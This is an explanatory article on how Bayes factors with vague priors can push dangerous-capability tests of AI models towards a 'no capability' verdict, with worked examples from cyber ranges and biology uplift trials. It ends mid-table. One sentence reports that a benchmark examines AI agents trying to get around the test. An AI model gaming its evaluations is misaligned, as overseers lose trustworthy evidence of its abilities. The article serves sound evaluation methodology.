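# Bayes factors with vague priors in dangerous-capability tests: do they favour a finding of no capability?

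## What is a Bayes factor, and what could it decide in a dangerous-capability test?

A Bayes factor measures how well one hypothesis predicted a set of data compared with another. If the data were five times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, the Bayes factor is 5. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, developed the method in the 1930s, building on earlier papers he wrote with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. Part of its appeal is that it can supply evidence *for* a hypothesis of no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

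That feature suits dangerous-capability tests, which check whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a virus. The developer usually hopes to find no such ability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) explain that they would typically use these tests to argue that a model lacks the abilities misuse requires, and so needs no mitigations. They call this argument, which relies on evidence that the abilities are absent, an "inability" safety case.

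The word "pass" is ambiguous here, because a model that passes the task by completing the attack has failed the safety check. *No-capability verdict* is a clearer term for the decision that a system lacks the hazardous ability, or falls below the level at which a company's safety policy calls for safeguards.

### Two kinds of test data

Some tests give a model the same task several times and count the successes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports results for an Anthropic model on two simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute thinks would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. It never finished the other, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems.

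The failure on Cooling Tower was less clear, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. The AI Security Institute warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The following month, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The newer version may have been better, so its successes do not prove that the April version had a hidden ability. But a count of zero always depends on the set-up (the tools, prompts and computing budget) as well as the model. Zeros can also result from under-elicitation, a test's failure to bring out an ability that the system has, and a Bayes factor computed from those zeros has the same problem.

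Other tests measure uplift, the difference between what people can accomplish with a model and without one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that testers measure it for novices, experts, organisations and states. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five of the 76 without.

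Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a larger uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer rather than at a lab bench, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

### Two hypotheses of unequal complexity

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. "No capability" then means that *p* has one specific value. That value is zero for a task that nobody completes by luck, such as a 32-step intrusion. If luck or careless grading can produce a success, the value is the floor rate, which is the success rate expected without the capability. For example, guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gives a floor rate of 25%. Statisticians call a hypothesis that fixes the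 unknown quantity at one value a *point null*.

"Capability" covers every rate above zero. The true rate might be 0.02 or 0.9, and evaluators who have never seen the system succeed have little evidence about which. Statisticians would call capability the more complex model because it has a free parameter, a quantity that the hypothesis leaves open. It is compatible with nine successes in ten attempts, with three, or with none if *p* is small. A rate of exactly zero is compatible only with no successes, so a single genuine success refutes it.

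In an uplift trial, "no capability" means that both groups have the same success rate, whatever that rate is, and "capability" means that the group with AI has a higher one. Jeffreys's first published tests, in 1935, included a similar comparison. According to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2017), Jeffreys compared a simpler hypothesis, with a single shared rate equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, to one with two separate rates, each equally likely to lie anywhere in that range.

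Late in life Jeffreys described his main idea as "putting half the probability into a constant being 0" and spreading the other half over a range of possible values. Etz and Wagenmakers show that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had used the same approach in 1932. In a case that looks very much like a capability test, Haldane asked what to conclude when a large sample contains no instance of some property, and he allowed a definite prior probability that the true rate was exactly zero.

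### From likelihood to Bayes factor

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data given a particular value of the unknown quantity. For *k* successes in *n* attempts it is

P(*k* successes | *p*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to arrange *k* successes among *n* attempts. Three successes in ten have a likelihood of 0.27 if *p* is 0.3, about 0.06 if *p* is 0.1, and zero if *p* is zero. When there are no successes the formula shrinks to (1 − *p*)^*n*.

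If both hypotheses fix the rate, the Bayes factor is the ratio of two likelihoods. Take ten attempts without a success, and compare a rate of 0 with a rate of 0.1. A model with a rate of 0 is certain to fail ten times, so the likelihood is 1. A model with a rate of 0.1 fails each attempt with probability 0.9 and all ten with probability 0.9^10, or 0.349. Therefore

BF01 = 1 / 0.9^10 = 1 / 0.349 = 2.9.

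The subscripts give the order of the division. BF01 has "no capability" on top, so values above 1 favour no capability. BF10 is the inverse, here 0.35.

The same ten failures give very different answers against other rates:

| Rate under "capability" | Probability of ten failures | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.028 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,024 |

Ten failures in ten tries are very weak evidence against a success rate of 1%, but nearly conclusive evidence against a rate of 50%. In *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015) argue more generally that data support a hypothesis only relative to a rival.

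So which row applies when "capability" just means some rate above zero? None of them does, yet. Morey and colleagues point out that a hypothesis covering many possible rates makes no definite prediction until somebody attaches weights to those rates. The *prior* is that set of weights, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each rate is, before the test, if the system has the capability. The *marginal likelihood* is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

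P(data | capability) = ∫ P(data | *p*) × π(*p*) d*p*,

where π(*p*) is the prior. The *Bayes factor* is one hypothesis's marginal likelihood divided by the other's. For a point null there is nothing to average, and the marginal likelihood is the plain likelihood.

A prior with only two values shows the arithmetic. Say that a capable system would have a rate of 0.1 or 0.3, with equal weight on each. The marginal likelihood of ten failures is then (0.349 + 0.028) / 2 = 0.188, and BF01 is 1 / 0.188 = 5.3. (Averaging the two Bayes factors in the table would give 19, which is wrong. The averaging comes before the division.)

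Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, the standard review of the subject, stress that the calculation averages over the possible values of the unknown quantity instead of using the one that best fits the data. The difference is large here, because the success rate that best fits ten failures is zero, or as near to zero as the capability hypothesis permits. An evaluator who used that rate would find the two hypotheses tied after ten failures or ten thousand.

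### What the number means

A Bayes factor measures how far the data should move someone's opinion. Where the opinion ends up depends also on where it started. *Prior odds* are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other before the test, and *posterior odds* are the same ratio afterwards. Wrinch and Jeffreys published the rule that connects them in 1921:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

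An evaluator who thinks "no capability" and "capability" equally likely starts at odds of 1 to 1. If "capability" is defined as a success rate of exactly 0.1, ten failures raise the odds of no capability to 2.9 to 1, a probability of 74%. A colleague who starts with an 80% probability of capability has odds of 1 to 4 for no capability. The same ten failures move those odds to 0.72 to 1, which still leaves a 58% probability of capability. Both evaluators used the same Bayes factor, so reading "BF01 = 2.9" as "the system is probably safe" assumes the first evaluator's starting odds.

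The word "prior" has two meanings here. Prior odds concern which hypothesis is true, while the prior inside the marginal likelihood concerns what the success rate would be if the capability hypothesis were true. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* (van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2020), written around a free statistics program, lists confusing the two as a common pitfall. An evaluator who starts from even odds can still affect the result through the choice of prior on the success rate.

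van Doorn and colleagues also give the verbal scale that many researchers use. A Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. The scale is a convention, and they offer it only as a rule of thumb. On the fixed-rate example, ten failures are weak evidence for no capability and an eleventh makes the evidence moderate, because BF01 creeps from 2.9 to 3.2. It takes 22 failures in a row to reach "strong". Wagenmakers, Love and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II*, joke that God surely loves a Bayes factor of 2.5 nearly as much as one of 3.5.

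Nothing in the mathematics makes 10 the right threshold for a test of virus-making. Kass and Raftery prefer 20 as the minimum for strong evidence, and they cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should bring the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1 before it decides a criminal trial.

A Bayes factor also differs from a *p-value*, the figure most published trials report. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Hong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.759 for their main comparison. Nine people completed the core sequence, four of them with AI, and if AI made no difference there would be about a 76% chance of finding four or more of the nine in the AI group. The result gives no reason to reject "no uplift", but the p-value doesn't measure how strongly the data support "no uplift", because it doesn't take into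 account how probable the result would be if AI did help.

Kass and Raftery describe biologists in this position. Their theory implied that two cell lines of the same strain of *E. coli* would show equal rates of a mutation. The observed rates were close, and a significance test failed to reject equality. The biologists believed they had fairly strong evidence for their theory, but the test could not measure how strong it was.

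The p-value and the Bayes factor differ even more when a model fails repeatedly. If the null is a success rate of zero, a run of failures has a p-value of 1 whether there are ten of them or a hundred. But BF01 against a success rate of 0.1 rises from 2.9 after ten failures to about 38,000 after a hundred. With other kinds of data and large samples, the p-value and the Bayes factor can point in opposite directions, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox.

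### Priors for people who know very little

To calculate a Bayes factor, evaluators must state in advance how often a dangerous system would succeed, which is often what they know least about. A common response is to use a *vague prior*, which is spread over a very wide range of values to express little knowledge. For example, uplift can be measured as the ratio of two groups' odds of success, which has no upper limit. Under a vague prior on that ratio, a tenfold advantage and a millionfold advantage might be about equally believable.

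An *improper prior* spreads probability evenly over an infinite range. Its total is infinite, whereas a probability distribution must add up to 1, so its height is arbitrary. A flat line at 1 and a flat line at 1,000 represent the same ignorance.

Researchers use priors like these without much worry when estimating the size of an effect, since a reasonably large sample soon outweighs them. Kass and Raftery warn that in testing, the choice of prior still affects the result as the data accumulate. The width of the prior can by itself shift the result in one direction, a problem often called Bartlett's paradox (hereafter the Bartlett effect). When evaluators use a vague prior to express their ignorance of a system's success rate, does the Bayes factor favour a finding of no capability more than the test results justify, and by enough to change the decision?

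## Why does a vague prior favour the simpler hypothesis?

The effect is easiest to derive for an average score. Unlike a success rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, an average score can in principle take any value, so nothing limits the width of the prior. Suppose 100 novices each plan two comparable laboratory procedures, one with an AI model's help and one without, and graders record how many more points each person scored with the model. These differences have a standard deviation *s* of 1 point, which the evaluators know in advance. On average, the novices scored 0.25 points higher with the model.

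The average of *n* = 100 such differences has a standard error of *s*/√*n* = 0.1 points, which is how far chance alone would typically move it. The observed average is therefore *z* = 2.5 standard errors from zero. A conventional two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.012, which is significant evidence of uplift by most journals' standards.

To calculate a Bayes factor, the evaluators also need a prior. The null hypothesis is that the true average uplift is exactly zero. Under the alternative, the true uplift could be positive or negative, and its prior is a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero with standard deviation *t*. About two-thirds of the curve's weight lies within *t* points of zero, so an evaluator who sets *t* to 1 expects an effect of roughly a point or less, while one who sets it to 100 finds an effect of 50 points entirely believable.

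### Spread and fit

If the null is true, only chance moves the observed average away from zero, so the average follows a normal curve with standard deviation *s*/√*n*. If the alternative is true, the true uplift also varies. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the average then follows a wider normal curve with variance *t*² + *s*²/*n*. This curve already averages over the prior, so its height at the observed average is the alternative's marginal likelihood. BF01 is the height of the null's curve at that point divided by the height of the alternative's.

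A normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation *d* has height exp(−*x*²/2*d*²) / (*d*√(2π)) at the point *x*. Put in the two standard deviations, divide, and replace *x* with *zs*/√*n*. The result is

BF01 = √(1 + *n t*²/*s*²) × exp(−(*z*²/2) × *n t*²/(*s*² + *n t*²)).

The square root is the width of the alternative's curve divided by the width of the null's. It measures the penalty for spreading predictions, because the area under each curve is 1, so a curve ten times as wide is a tenth as high. The exponential measures fit. It equals 1 when the observed average is zero and shrinks as the average moves away from zero, which lowers BF01 and shifts the evidence towards the alternative.

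With *t* = 1, the square root is √101 = 10.05 and the exponential is exp(−3.125 × 100/101) = 0.0453. Their product is 0.46, so the data are about 2.2 times as probable under the alternative, which is weak evidence of uplift. Wider priors reverse the verdict:

| Prior width *t* | Prior weight within two standard errors of the observed average | Spread factor | Fit factor | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
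| 1 | 15% | 10.05 | 0.0453 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 100.0 | 0.0440 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.16% | 1,000 | 0.0439 | 44 |

The data are the same in every row. On the usual verbal scale, the Bayes factor in the last row counts as strong evidence that the model gives no uplift at all, even though most journals would report the trial as a positive result.

The fit factor hardly moves because it can never fall below 1/23, or 0.044. The data are 23 times as probable under the uplift that best matches them, 0.25 points, as under zero, and no prior can improve on that. The spread factor can grow without limit. Once the prior is wide enough to include the uplifts that match the data, widening it further only adds uplifts that match very badly, such as 40 points or −70, and these lower the average probability of the data.

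Jeffreys explained this in 1936 in terms of coincidences. If an effect could lie anywhere in a long range, its landing in the short stretch near zero where the observations put it would be remarkable. If there is no effect, it would be remarkable for the observations to fall several standard errors from zero. "In each case we adopt the less remarkable coincidence," Jeffreys wrote later. A vaguer prior widens the range, which makes the first coincidence more remarkable but does not affect the second.

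A wide enough prior can overturn a significant result. For the novices, BF01 passes 1 when *t* reaches about 2.3 points, or 23 standard errors. The width required rises steeply with *z*. The prior must be only 7 times as wide as the standard error for a result two standard errors from zero, but 90 times as wide for a result three away and about 270,000 times as wide for a result five away. Cousins (2013), a physicist, works through this comparison in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*. Particle physicists can meet such ratios in practice, since they measure some quantities very precisely and have little idea how large a new effect would be. Cousins notes that many statisticians call the penalty for width the "Ockham factor", after Ockham's razor, and consider it desirable in general.

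Narrowing the prior helps the alternative only up to a point. For these data, BF10 peaks at 5.5, when *t* = 0.23 points. At smaller widths the alternative becomes hard to distinguish from the null, and the Bayes factor falls back towards 1. So even an evaluator who chose the width after seeing the data, to make the strongest case for uplift, would get only moderate evidence from a p-value of 0.012. Ruling out negative uplift in advance would roughly halve each BF01 in the table, but BF01 would still grow tenfold with each tenfold widening of the prior.

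The effect is larger when the test finds no difference. If the novices' average difference had been exactly zero, the fit factor would be 1 and BF01 would equal the spread factor, which is 10 with *t* = 1 and 1,000 with *t* = 100. Both figures favour no uplift, as they should, but the prior alone makes the second 100 times as large.

### A larger sample with the same p-value

Now keep *t* at 1 and enlarge the trial, with *z* still at 2.5:

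| Participants | Observed average uplift | p-value | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 44 |

These are the same three Bayes factors as before. For a given *z*, the formula depends on the sample size *n* and the prior width *t* only through *n t*²/*s*², so multiplying the sample size by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the prior width by 10.

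The two tables nevertheless differ in what changes: the prior in the first, which shows the Bartlett effect, and the data in the second, which shows the Lindley effect. A larger trial has a smaller standard error, so an average that remains 2.5 standard errors from zero must be closer to zero in points. With a million participants, the average is a 400th of a point, far smaller than the effects of around a point that the evaluators expected under their prior. Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, suggests reading such a test as a choice between zero and the scale of effect that the prior favours. On that reading, the test favours zero because a 400th of a point is much closer to zero than to a whole point.

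Even without a prior, a result with a small p-value from a huge sample can strongly favour the null over a particular rival. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) gives a numerical version of an example from the statistician Jack Good. Suppose somebody suspects that a coin lands heads 57% of the time, and 16,700 tosses give 8,517 heads, or 51%. The p-value against a fair coin is just under 0.01. But 51% is far closer to 50% than to 57%, so the data are about 10^51 times as probable if the coin is fair as if it lands heads 57% of the time.

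In practice, though, a p-value rarely stays the same as the sample grows. In *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's paradox*, Christian Robert (2013) points out that if an effect is real, *z* keeps growing with the sample, and both the p-value and BF01 approach zero. Suppose the true uplift is 0.25 points and the evaluators test 400 novices instead of 100. They should expect an average near 0.25 again, but it would now be five standard errors from zero. BF10 would then be about 13,000 with *t* = 1 and 134 with *t* = 100. The vague prior still makes BF10 nearly 100 times smaller, but both priors now lead to the same decision.

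The Bartlett effect is the more immediate concern for a dangerous-capability test. Tests of human uplift are expensive, so an evaluator may have only one modest set of data, but they can change the prior in a few seconds.

### Why the same priors are harmless in estimation

In estimation, by contrast, the width of the prior hardly matters. Assuming the alternative hypothesis, the best estimate of the uplift from the first trial's data is the observed average multiplied by *n t*²/(*s*² + *n t*²). That is 0.248 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.44) with *t* = 1 and 0.250 points (0.05 to 0.45) with *t* = 100. Increasing *t* a hundredfold moves the estimate by about a fortieth of a standard error, but multiplies BF01 by 96.

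Widening a nearly flat prior changes a Bayes factor much more than an estimate because the two make different comparisons. An estimate compares one possible uplift with another, say 0.2 points with 0.3. Widening the prior lowers its height at both values by the same proportion, so the comparison is unaffected. A Bayes factor compares the whole alternative with the null. The null has no prior on the uplift, so widening the prior lowers only the alternative's side of the comparison and shifts the Bayes factor towards the null. Cousins remarks that this can surprise people used to Bayesian estimation.

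An improper prior takes this to the extreme. If its height is *c* at every possible uplift, the alternative's marginal likelihood is *c* times the area under the likelihood curve, which here is 1, so it is simply *c*. The null's curve has a height of 0.175 at the observed average, and

BF01 = 0.175 / *c*.

But *c* is arbitrary. With *c* = 1 the Bayes factor is 0.175, moderate evidence of uplift, and with *c* = 0.001 it is 175, strong evidence of no uplift. In estimation, *c* appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving an ordinary interval of 0.05 to 0.45 points. The Bayes factor is undefined because *c* appears in it only once and so doesn't cancel.

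If evaluators try to avoid the arbitrary constant by starting with a proper prior and letting *t* grow without limit, BF01 goes to infinity and, with fixed prior odds, the result favours the null whatever the data. In *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox*, Villa and Walker (2015) consider adjusting the prior odds as *t* grows and find that no adjustment works. If the odds on the alternative grow in proportion to *t*, the null's prior probability shrinks to zero but its posterior probability does not, even though no evidence should be able to raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. If the odds grow faster than *t*, the result favours the alternative whatever the data.

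Robert considers it coherent that the null is favoured in the first case. As the prior spreads, the share of its probability in any region compatible with the data shrinks towards zero. Someone who refuses to express any view about the size of an effect has given no reason to choose "some effect" over the null's specific value. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does little to help an evaluator who chose a vague prior to stay neutral.

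The result also depends on what "vague" means. Fowlie considers a prior that gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, so that an uplift between 0.001 and 0.01 points is as likely as one between 1 and 10. If the range widens at both ends at the same rate, BF01 cannot end up above 4. It settles at 2, because half the weight goes to uplifts far too large to fit the data and half to uplifts so tiny that they fit as well as zero. This removes most of the penalty, but the alternative hypothesis then consists largely of effects nobody could detect or would worry about. The prior also still becomes improper in the limit, with its own arbitrary constant.

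### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

Jeffreys described both effects from the start. Wagenmakers and Ly collected his statements on the subject from 16 articles and two books published between 1935 and 1957. In the 1935 article, Jeffreys warned that no fixed multiple of the standard error could test for a real difference, because the multiple must rise with the number of observations. He also noted that if the possible range of an effect is infinite, no number of observations will establish that the effect exists.

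Jeffreys's favourite example was the orbit of Venus. Astronomers had found an unexplained motion in the orbit that was 3.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0004. A real motion of that kind would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. But the estimate came from 12,319 observations, and Jeffreys calculated a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of no real motion. In 1937 he asked Ronald Fisher, who had popularised the p-value, whether any statistician had ever dismissed so large a deviation as chance. Fisher was inclined to accept the astronomers' judgement that it was chance, but he thought the probability was small enough to claim significance if anybody had a theory that required the motion.

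Jeffreys expected such conflicts to be very rare, and few statisticians took notice of them. Dennis Lindley, who had attended his lectures, drew wide attention to the problem two decades later. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, gave the null a definite prior probability and spread the rest evenly over an interval. He then asked what a result exactly at the 5% significance level would do to an initial 50% belief in the null. With 10 observations the belief falls to 16%. With 300 it is back at 50%, and with 100,000 it reaches 95%. An experimenter could thus be 95% confident that an effect exists and 95% sure that it does not. (Lindley's text says that about 10,000 observations would produce this contrast, but his own table gives only 85% at that point.)

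Lindley defended putting a lump of probability on the null with an example from telepathy research. People without telepathic powers who guess among five cards would be right one time in five, and he thought that value fundamentally different from any other, however close. The same argument could be made for an AI model that has never been trained on anything relevant to a task. It is harder to make for a large general-purpose model, because its training data usually includes something useful.

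Lindley's formula mistakenly left out the height of the prior, which is 1/*I* when the prior is spread evenly over an interval of length *I*. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the interval is one unit long. Maurice Bartlett pointed this out in the same journal later that year. According to Wagenmakers and Ly, an editorial note added that Lindley agreed and apologised, and that the mistake did not undermine his argument or examples.

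The omitted factor, the interval's length, nevertheless accounts for the whole Bartlett effect. In *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, the statistician Miodrag Lovric (2025) calculates that Lindley's set-up, with an interval one unit long, needs 105,685 observations to produce the 95% contradiction. With an interval ten units long, BF01 would be ten times as large at every sample size, and about 1,057 observations would be enough. Bartlett observed that the most natural way to express ignorance, an infinite interval, leads to certainty that the null is true, which he called a "silly answer".

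He suggested that researchers who plan a large study probably expect a small effect, so the width of the prior, *t*, might shrink as the planned sample grows. Jeffreys had considered and rejected that idea in 1937, and Wagenmakers and Ly reject it too. If *t* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the spread factor stays constant. With *t* equal to the standard error, for example, BF01 could never exceed √2, about 1.4, even after a million observations with an average of exactly zero. A test built this way could never give a developer good evidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

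Jeffreys explained better why a prior for estimation does not suit a test. In the 1948 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, he argued that suggesting a quantity might be zero implies some presumption that it is fairly small. An evaluator who takes "no uplift" seriously enough to test it cannot consider uplifts of half a point and 50 points about equally believable.

### Which of them is Lindley's paradox?

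Statisticians have attached Lindley's name to both effects. Berger and Sellke (1987) define the paradox by a fixed prior, a fixed p-value and a growing sample. But Robert's *A Note on Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (1993) defines it as the certain acceptance of a point null when the prior's variance goes to infinity, and Villa and Walker also attribute this result to Lindley. Shafer (1982) describes a disagreement between significance tests and a Bayesian analysis with a "diffuse" alternative, which involves a wide prior, but he doesn't say that its width changes.

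Lovric argues that Robert's definition is a mistake, because Lindley accidentally left the width of the prior out of his equation and so could hardly have been studying its influence. Lovric would keep Lindley's name for the effect of sample size and call the effect of prior width "Bartlett's Anomaly". In his 2013 paper, Robert presents the widening prior as a second interpretation of the same paradox and stresses that the two interpretations are mathematically equivalent.

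Lovric correctly describes what Lindley wrote, and Robert is right about the formula. The distinction between the Bartlett and Lindley effects still matters because a remedy for one may not fix the other. Evaluators can deal with the Bartlett effect by justifying a sensible, finite width for their prior. The Lindley effect remains under any fixed prior of the usual kind, so Lovric wants to replace the point null with an interval of negligible effects.

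The Bartlett effect is also easier to exploit than the Lindley effect. To use the Lindley effect, a developer would have to run an enormous trial and get a result that was only just significant. Exploiting the Bartlett effect requires no new data, and Lovric warns that analysts could use it to "prove" any null hypothesis they liked. In the trial with 100 novices, an evaluator who starts from even odds ends with a 31% probability of no uplift if *t* is 1, and 98% if *t* is 100.

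## What changes when the data are successes and failures?

Most dangerous-capability tests count successes instead of averaging scores. The widest even spread for a success rate is a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That prior is proper, so its height isn't arbitrary. This limits how far widening the range can push the Bayes factor towards no capability for a given number of attempts. But with a flat prior, ten failed attempts are enough to give a Bayes factor that counts as strong evidence of no capability on the usual verbal scale.

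### Ten failures in ten attempts

In its April 2026 tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Claude Mythos Preview with older models on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs each. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, so both older models scored 0 of 10.

If "no capability" means a success rate of exactly zero, the probability of ten failures is 1. For "capability", the usual choice of prior is a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a height proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, and raising *b* shifts the weight towards low rates. When *a* is 1, the height is *b*(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and the marginal likelihood of *n* failures in *n* attempts is

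∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* × *b*(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) d*p* = *b*/(*b* + *n*).

Dividing 1 by this gives

BF01 = (*b* + *n*)/*b*.

For 0 of 10, three choices of *b* give very different answers:

| Prior under "capability" | Mean rate | Weight on rates above 10% | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 50% | 90% | 11 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 39% | 2.1 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.003% | 1.1 |

Haldane reached the flat-prior result in 1932. As Etz and Wagenmakers recount, he found that *n* failures raise the probability of a zero rate from *k* to (*n* + 1)*k*/(*nk* + 1). An evaluator who starts at 50% reaches 92% after ten failures. Haldane also noted that the probability approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *k* is.

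BF01 is 11 because the flat prior made successes likely and none occurred. Under that prior, every count from 0 to 10 is equally probable, so ten failures have a probability of 1/11. Nine-tenths of the prior's weight is on rates above 10%, where ten failures have an average probability of only about 3%. The remaining tenth supplies more than two-thirds of the marginal likelihood. If the evaluators had spread the prior evenly between 0 and 10% instead, BF01 would have been 1.6. Extending the range to 50% gives 5.5, and extending it to 100% gives 11. This is the Bartlett effect again, except that the range cannot be extended further because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

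(A prior can still take BF01 past 11 by favouring high rates. Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 90%, gives about 92,000. But that prior isn't vague. It expresses a confident belief that a capable model would nearly always succeed.)

A conventional upper bound on the success rate needs no prior. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) gives the one-sided 95% bound after *n* failures as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten failures the bound is 25.9%, because a model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time. So the ten failures that yield "strong evidence" of no capability under a flat prior are also compatible with a model that succeeds once in four attempts. Chang's main point is that a run of failures can support a claim that the rate is below some small number, but never that it is exactly zero. It takes 299 consecutive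 failures to bring the bound below 1%.

The two calculations are consistent. The flat prior puts much of the capability hypothesis's weight on success rates such as 50% or 90%, which ten failures all but rule out. An evaluator worried about a model that succeeds one time in twenty learns almost nothing from a BF01 of 11.

The count also leaves out how far the failed attempts got. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview, but the Bayes factor of 11 for "Opus 4.6 cannot do this" does not reflect these partial results.

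The limit of *n* + 1 also does not hold when a test has several tasks, each with its own success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports, for example, that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges in one suite, and there is no reason to think that all 197 share one success rate. Suppose a model fails ten times on each of three tasks. With one shared rate and a flat prior, BF01 is 31. With a separate, independent flat prior for each task, it is 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331, which is about 43 times as much evidence for no capability. The second analysis assumes that failure on one task is irrelevant to the chance of success on the next, which is hard to believe of three similar hacking problems.

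### Exactly zero, or a floor rate?

One genuine success refutes a null of exactly zero, so BF10 is infinite under any prior that allows for some capability. This is reasonable for a long intrusion. Mythos Preview completed three attacks, which settled the question regardless of the choice of *b*.

It can be difficult to decide whether a success is genuine. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents find and repair flaws in real software, shows how much can depend on the grading. An agent passes the first stage if its input makes the program crash. It passes the fourth and last stage only if its repair also stops the crash caused by the flaw the benchmark's designers intended it to find. A grader who stopped at the first stage would credit the agent with finding that flaw, though it might have found a different one. *CyberGym-E2E* also examines cases in which agents tried to get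 around the test.

Now suppose that the floor rate is 2%. In 20 attempts, a model without the ability would record at least one success a third of the time, and each time a null of exactly zero would go down to an infinite Bayes factor. A null at the floor rate survives. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, the marginal likelihood under a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is

C(*n*, *k*) × B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) / B(*a*, *b*),

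where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a Beta curve equal 1. With a flat prior this simplifies to 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*.

At a floor rate of 2%, the probability of 3 successes in 20 trials is 1,140 × 0.02³ × 0.98^17 = 0.0065. Under the flat prior it is 1/21 = 0.0476, so BF10 is 7.4, which is moderate evidence of capability. Removing rates below the floor from the prior raises BF10 only to 7.5. A conventional test supports the same conclusion, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Fewer successes favour the null, with a BF01 of 1.1 for two successes, 5.7 for one and 14 for none.

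The floor rate is the safer null because a single grading error can't rule it out, but evaluators have to know what the floor is. If it were 1%, the same 3 of 20 would give a BF10 of about 50. If it were 5%, BF01 would be 1.25, and the evidence would very slightly favour no capability. A floor can also make a rare ability hard to detect, since a model that completes an attack in 2% of attempts would produce the same counts as one that never does but benefits from careless grading. Where possible, evaluators should first confirm each apparent success by reading its record.

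Restricting the prior to rates between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent the Lindley effect. Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, discuss an experiment in which a person with alleged psychic powers tried to influence a random generator whose floor rate was 50%. There were 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, or 50.018%. The p-value is about 0.0003, but under a Beta(½, ½) prior, which leans slightly towards rates near 0 and 1, BF01 is about 19 in favour of no psychic powers. Tests with ten or twenty attempts are far too small to produce such a large conflict between the p-value and the Bayes factor.

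### The same vagueness on another scale

Many statistical models describe a success rate by its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 10% has −2.2 and a rate of 0.1% has −6.9. The scale has no end in either direction, so an evaluator can put a normal prior on it and widen that prior without limit. The table uses normal priors centred on zero, which corresponds to a rate of 50%:

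| Prior under "capability" | BF01 for 0 of 10, null of zero | BF01 for 3 of 20, floor of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the rate | 11 | 0.14 |
| Normal on log-odds, standard deviation 10 | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| Normal on log-odds, standard deviation 100 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
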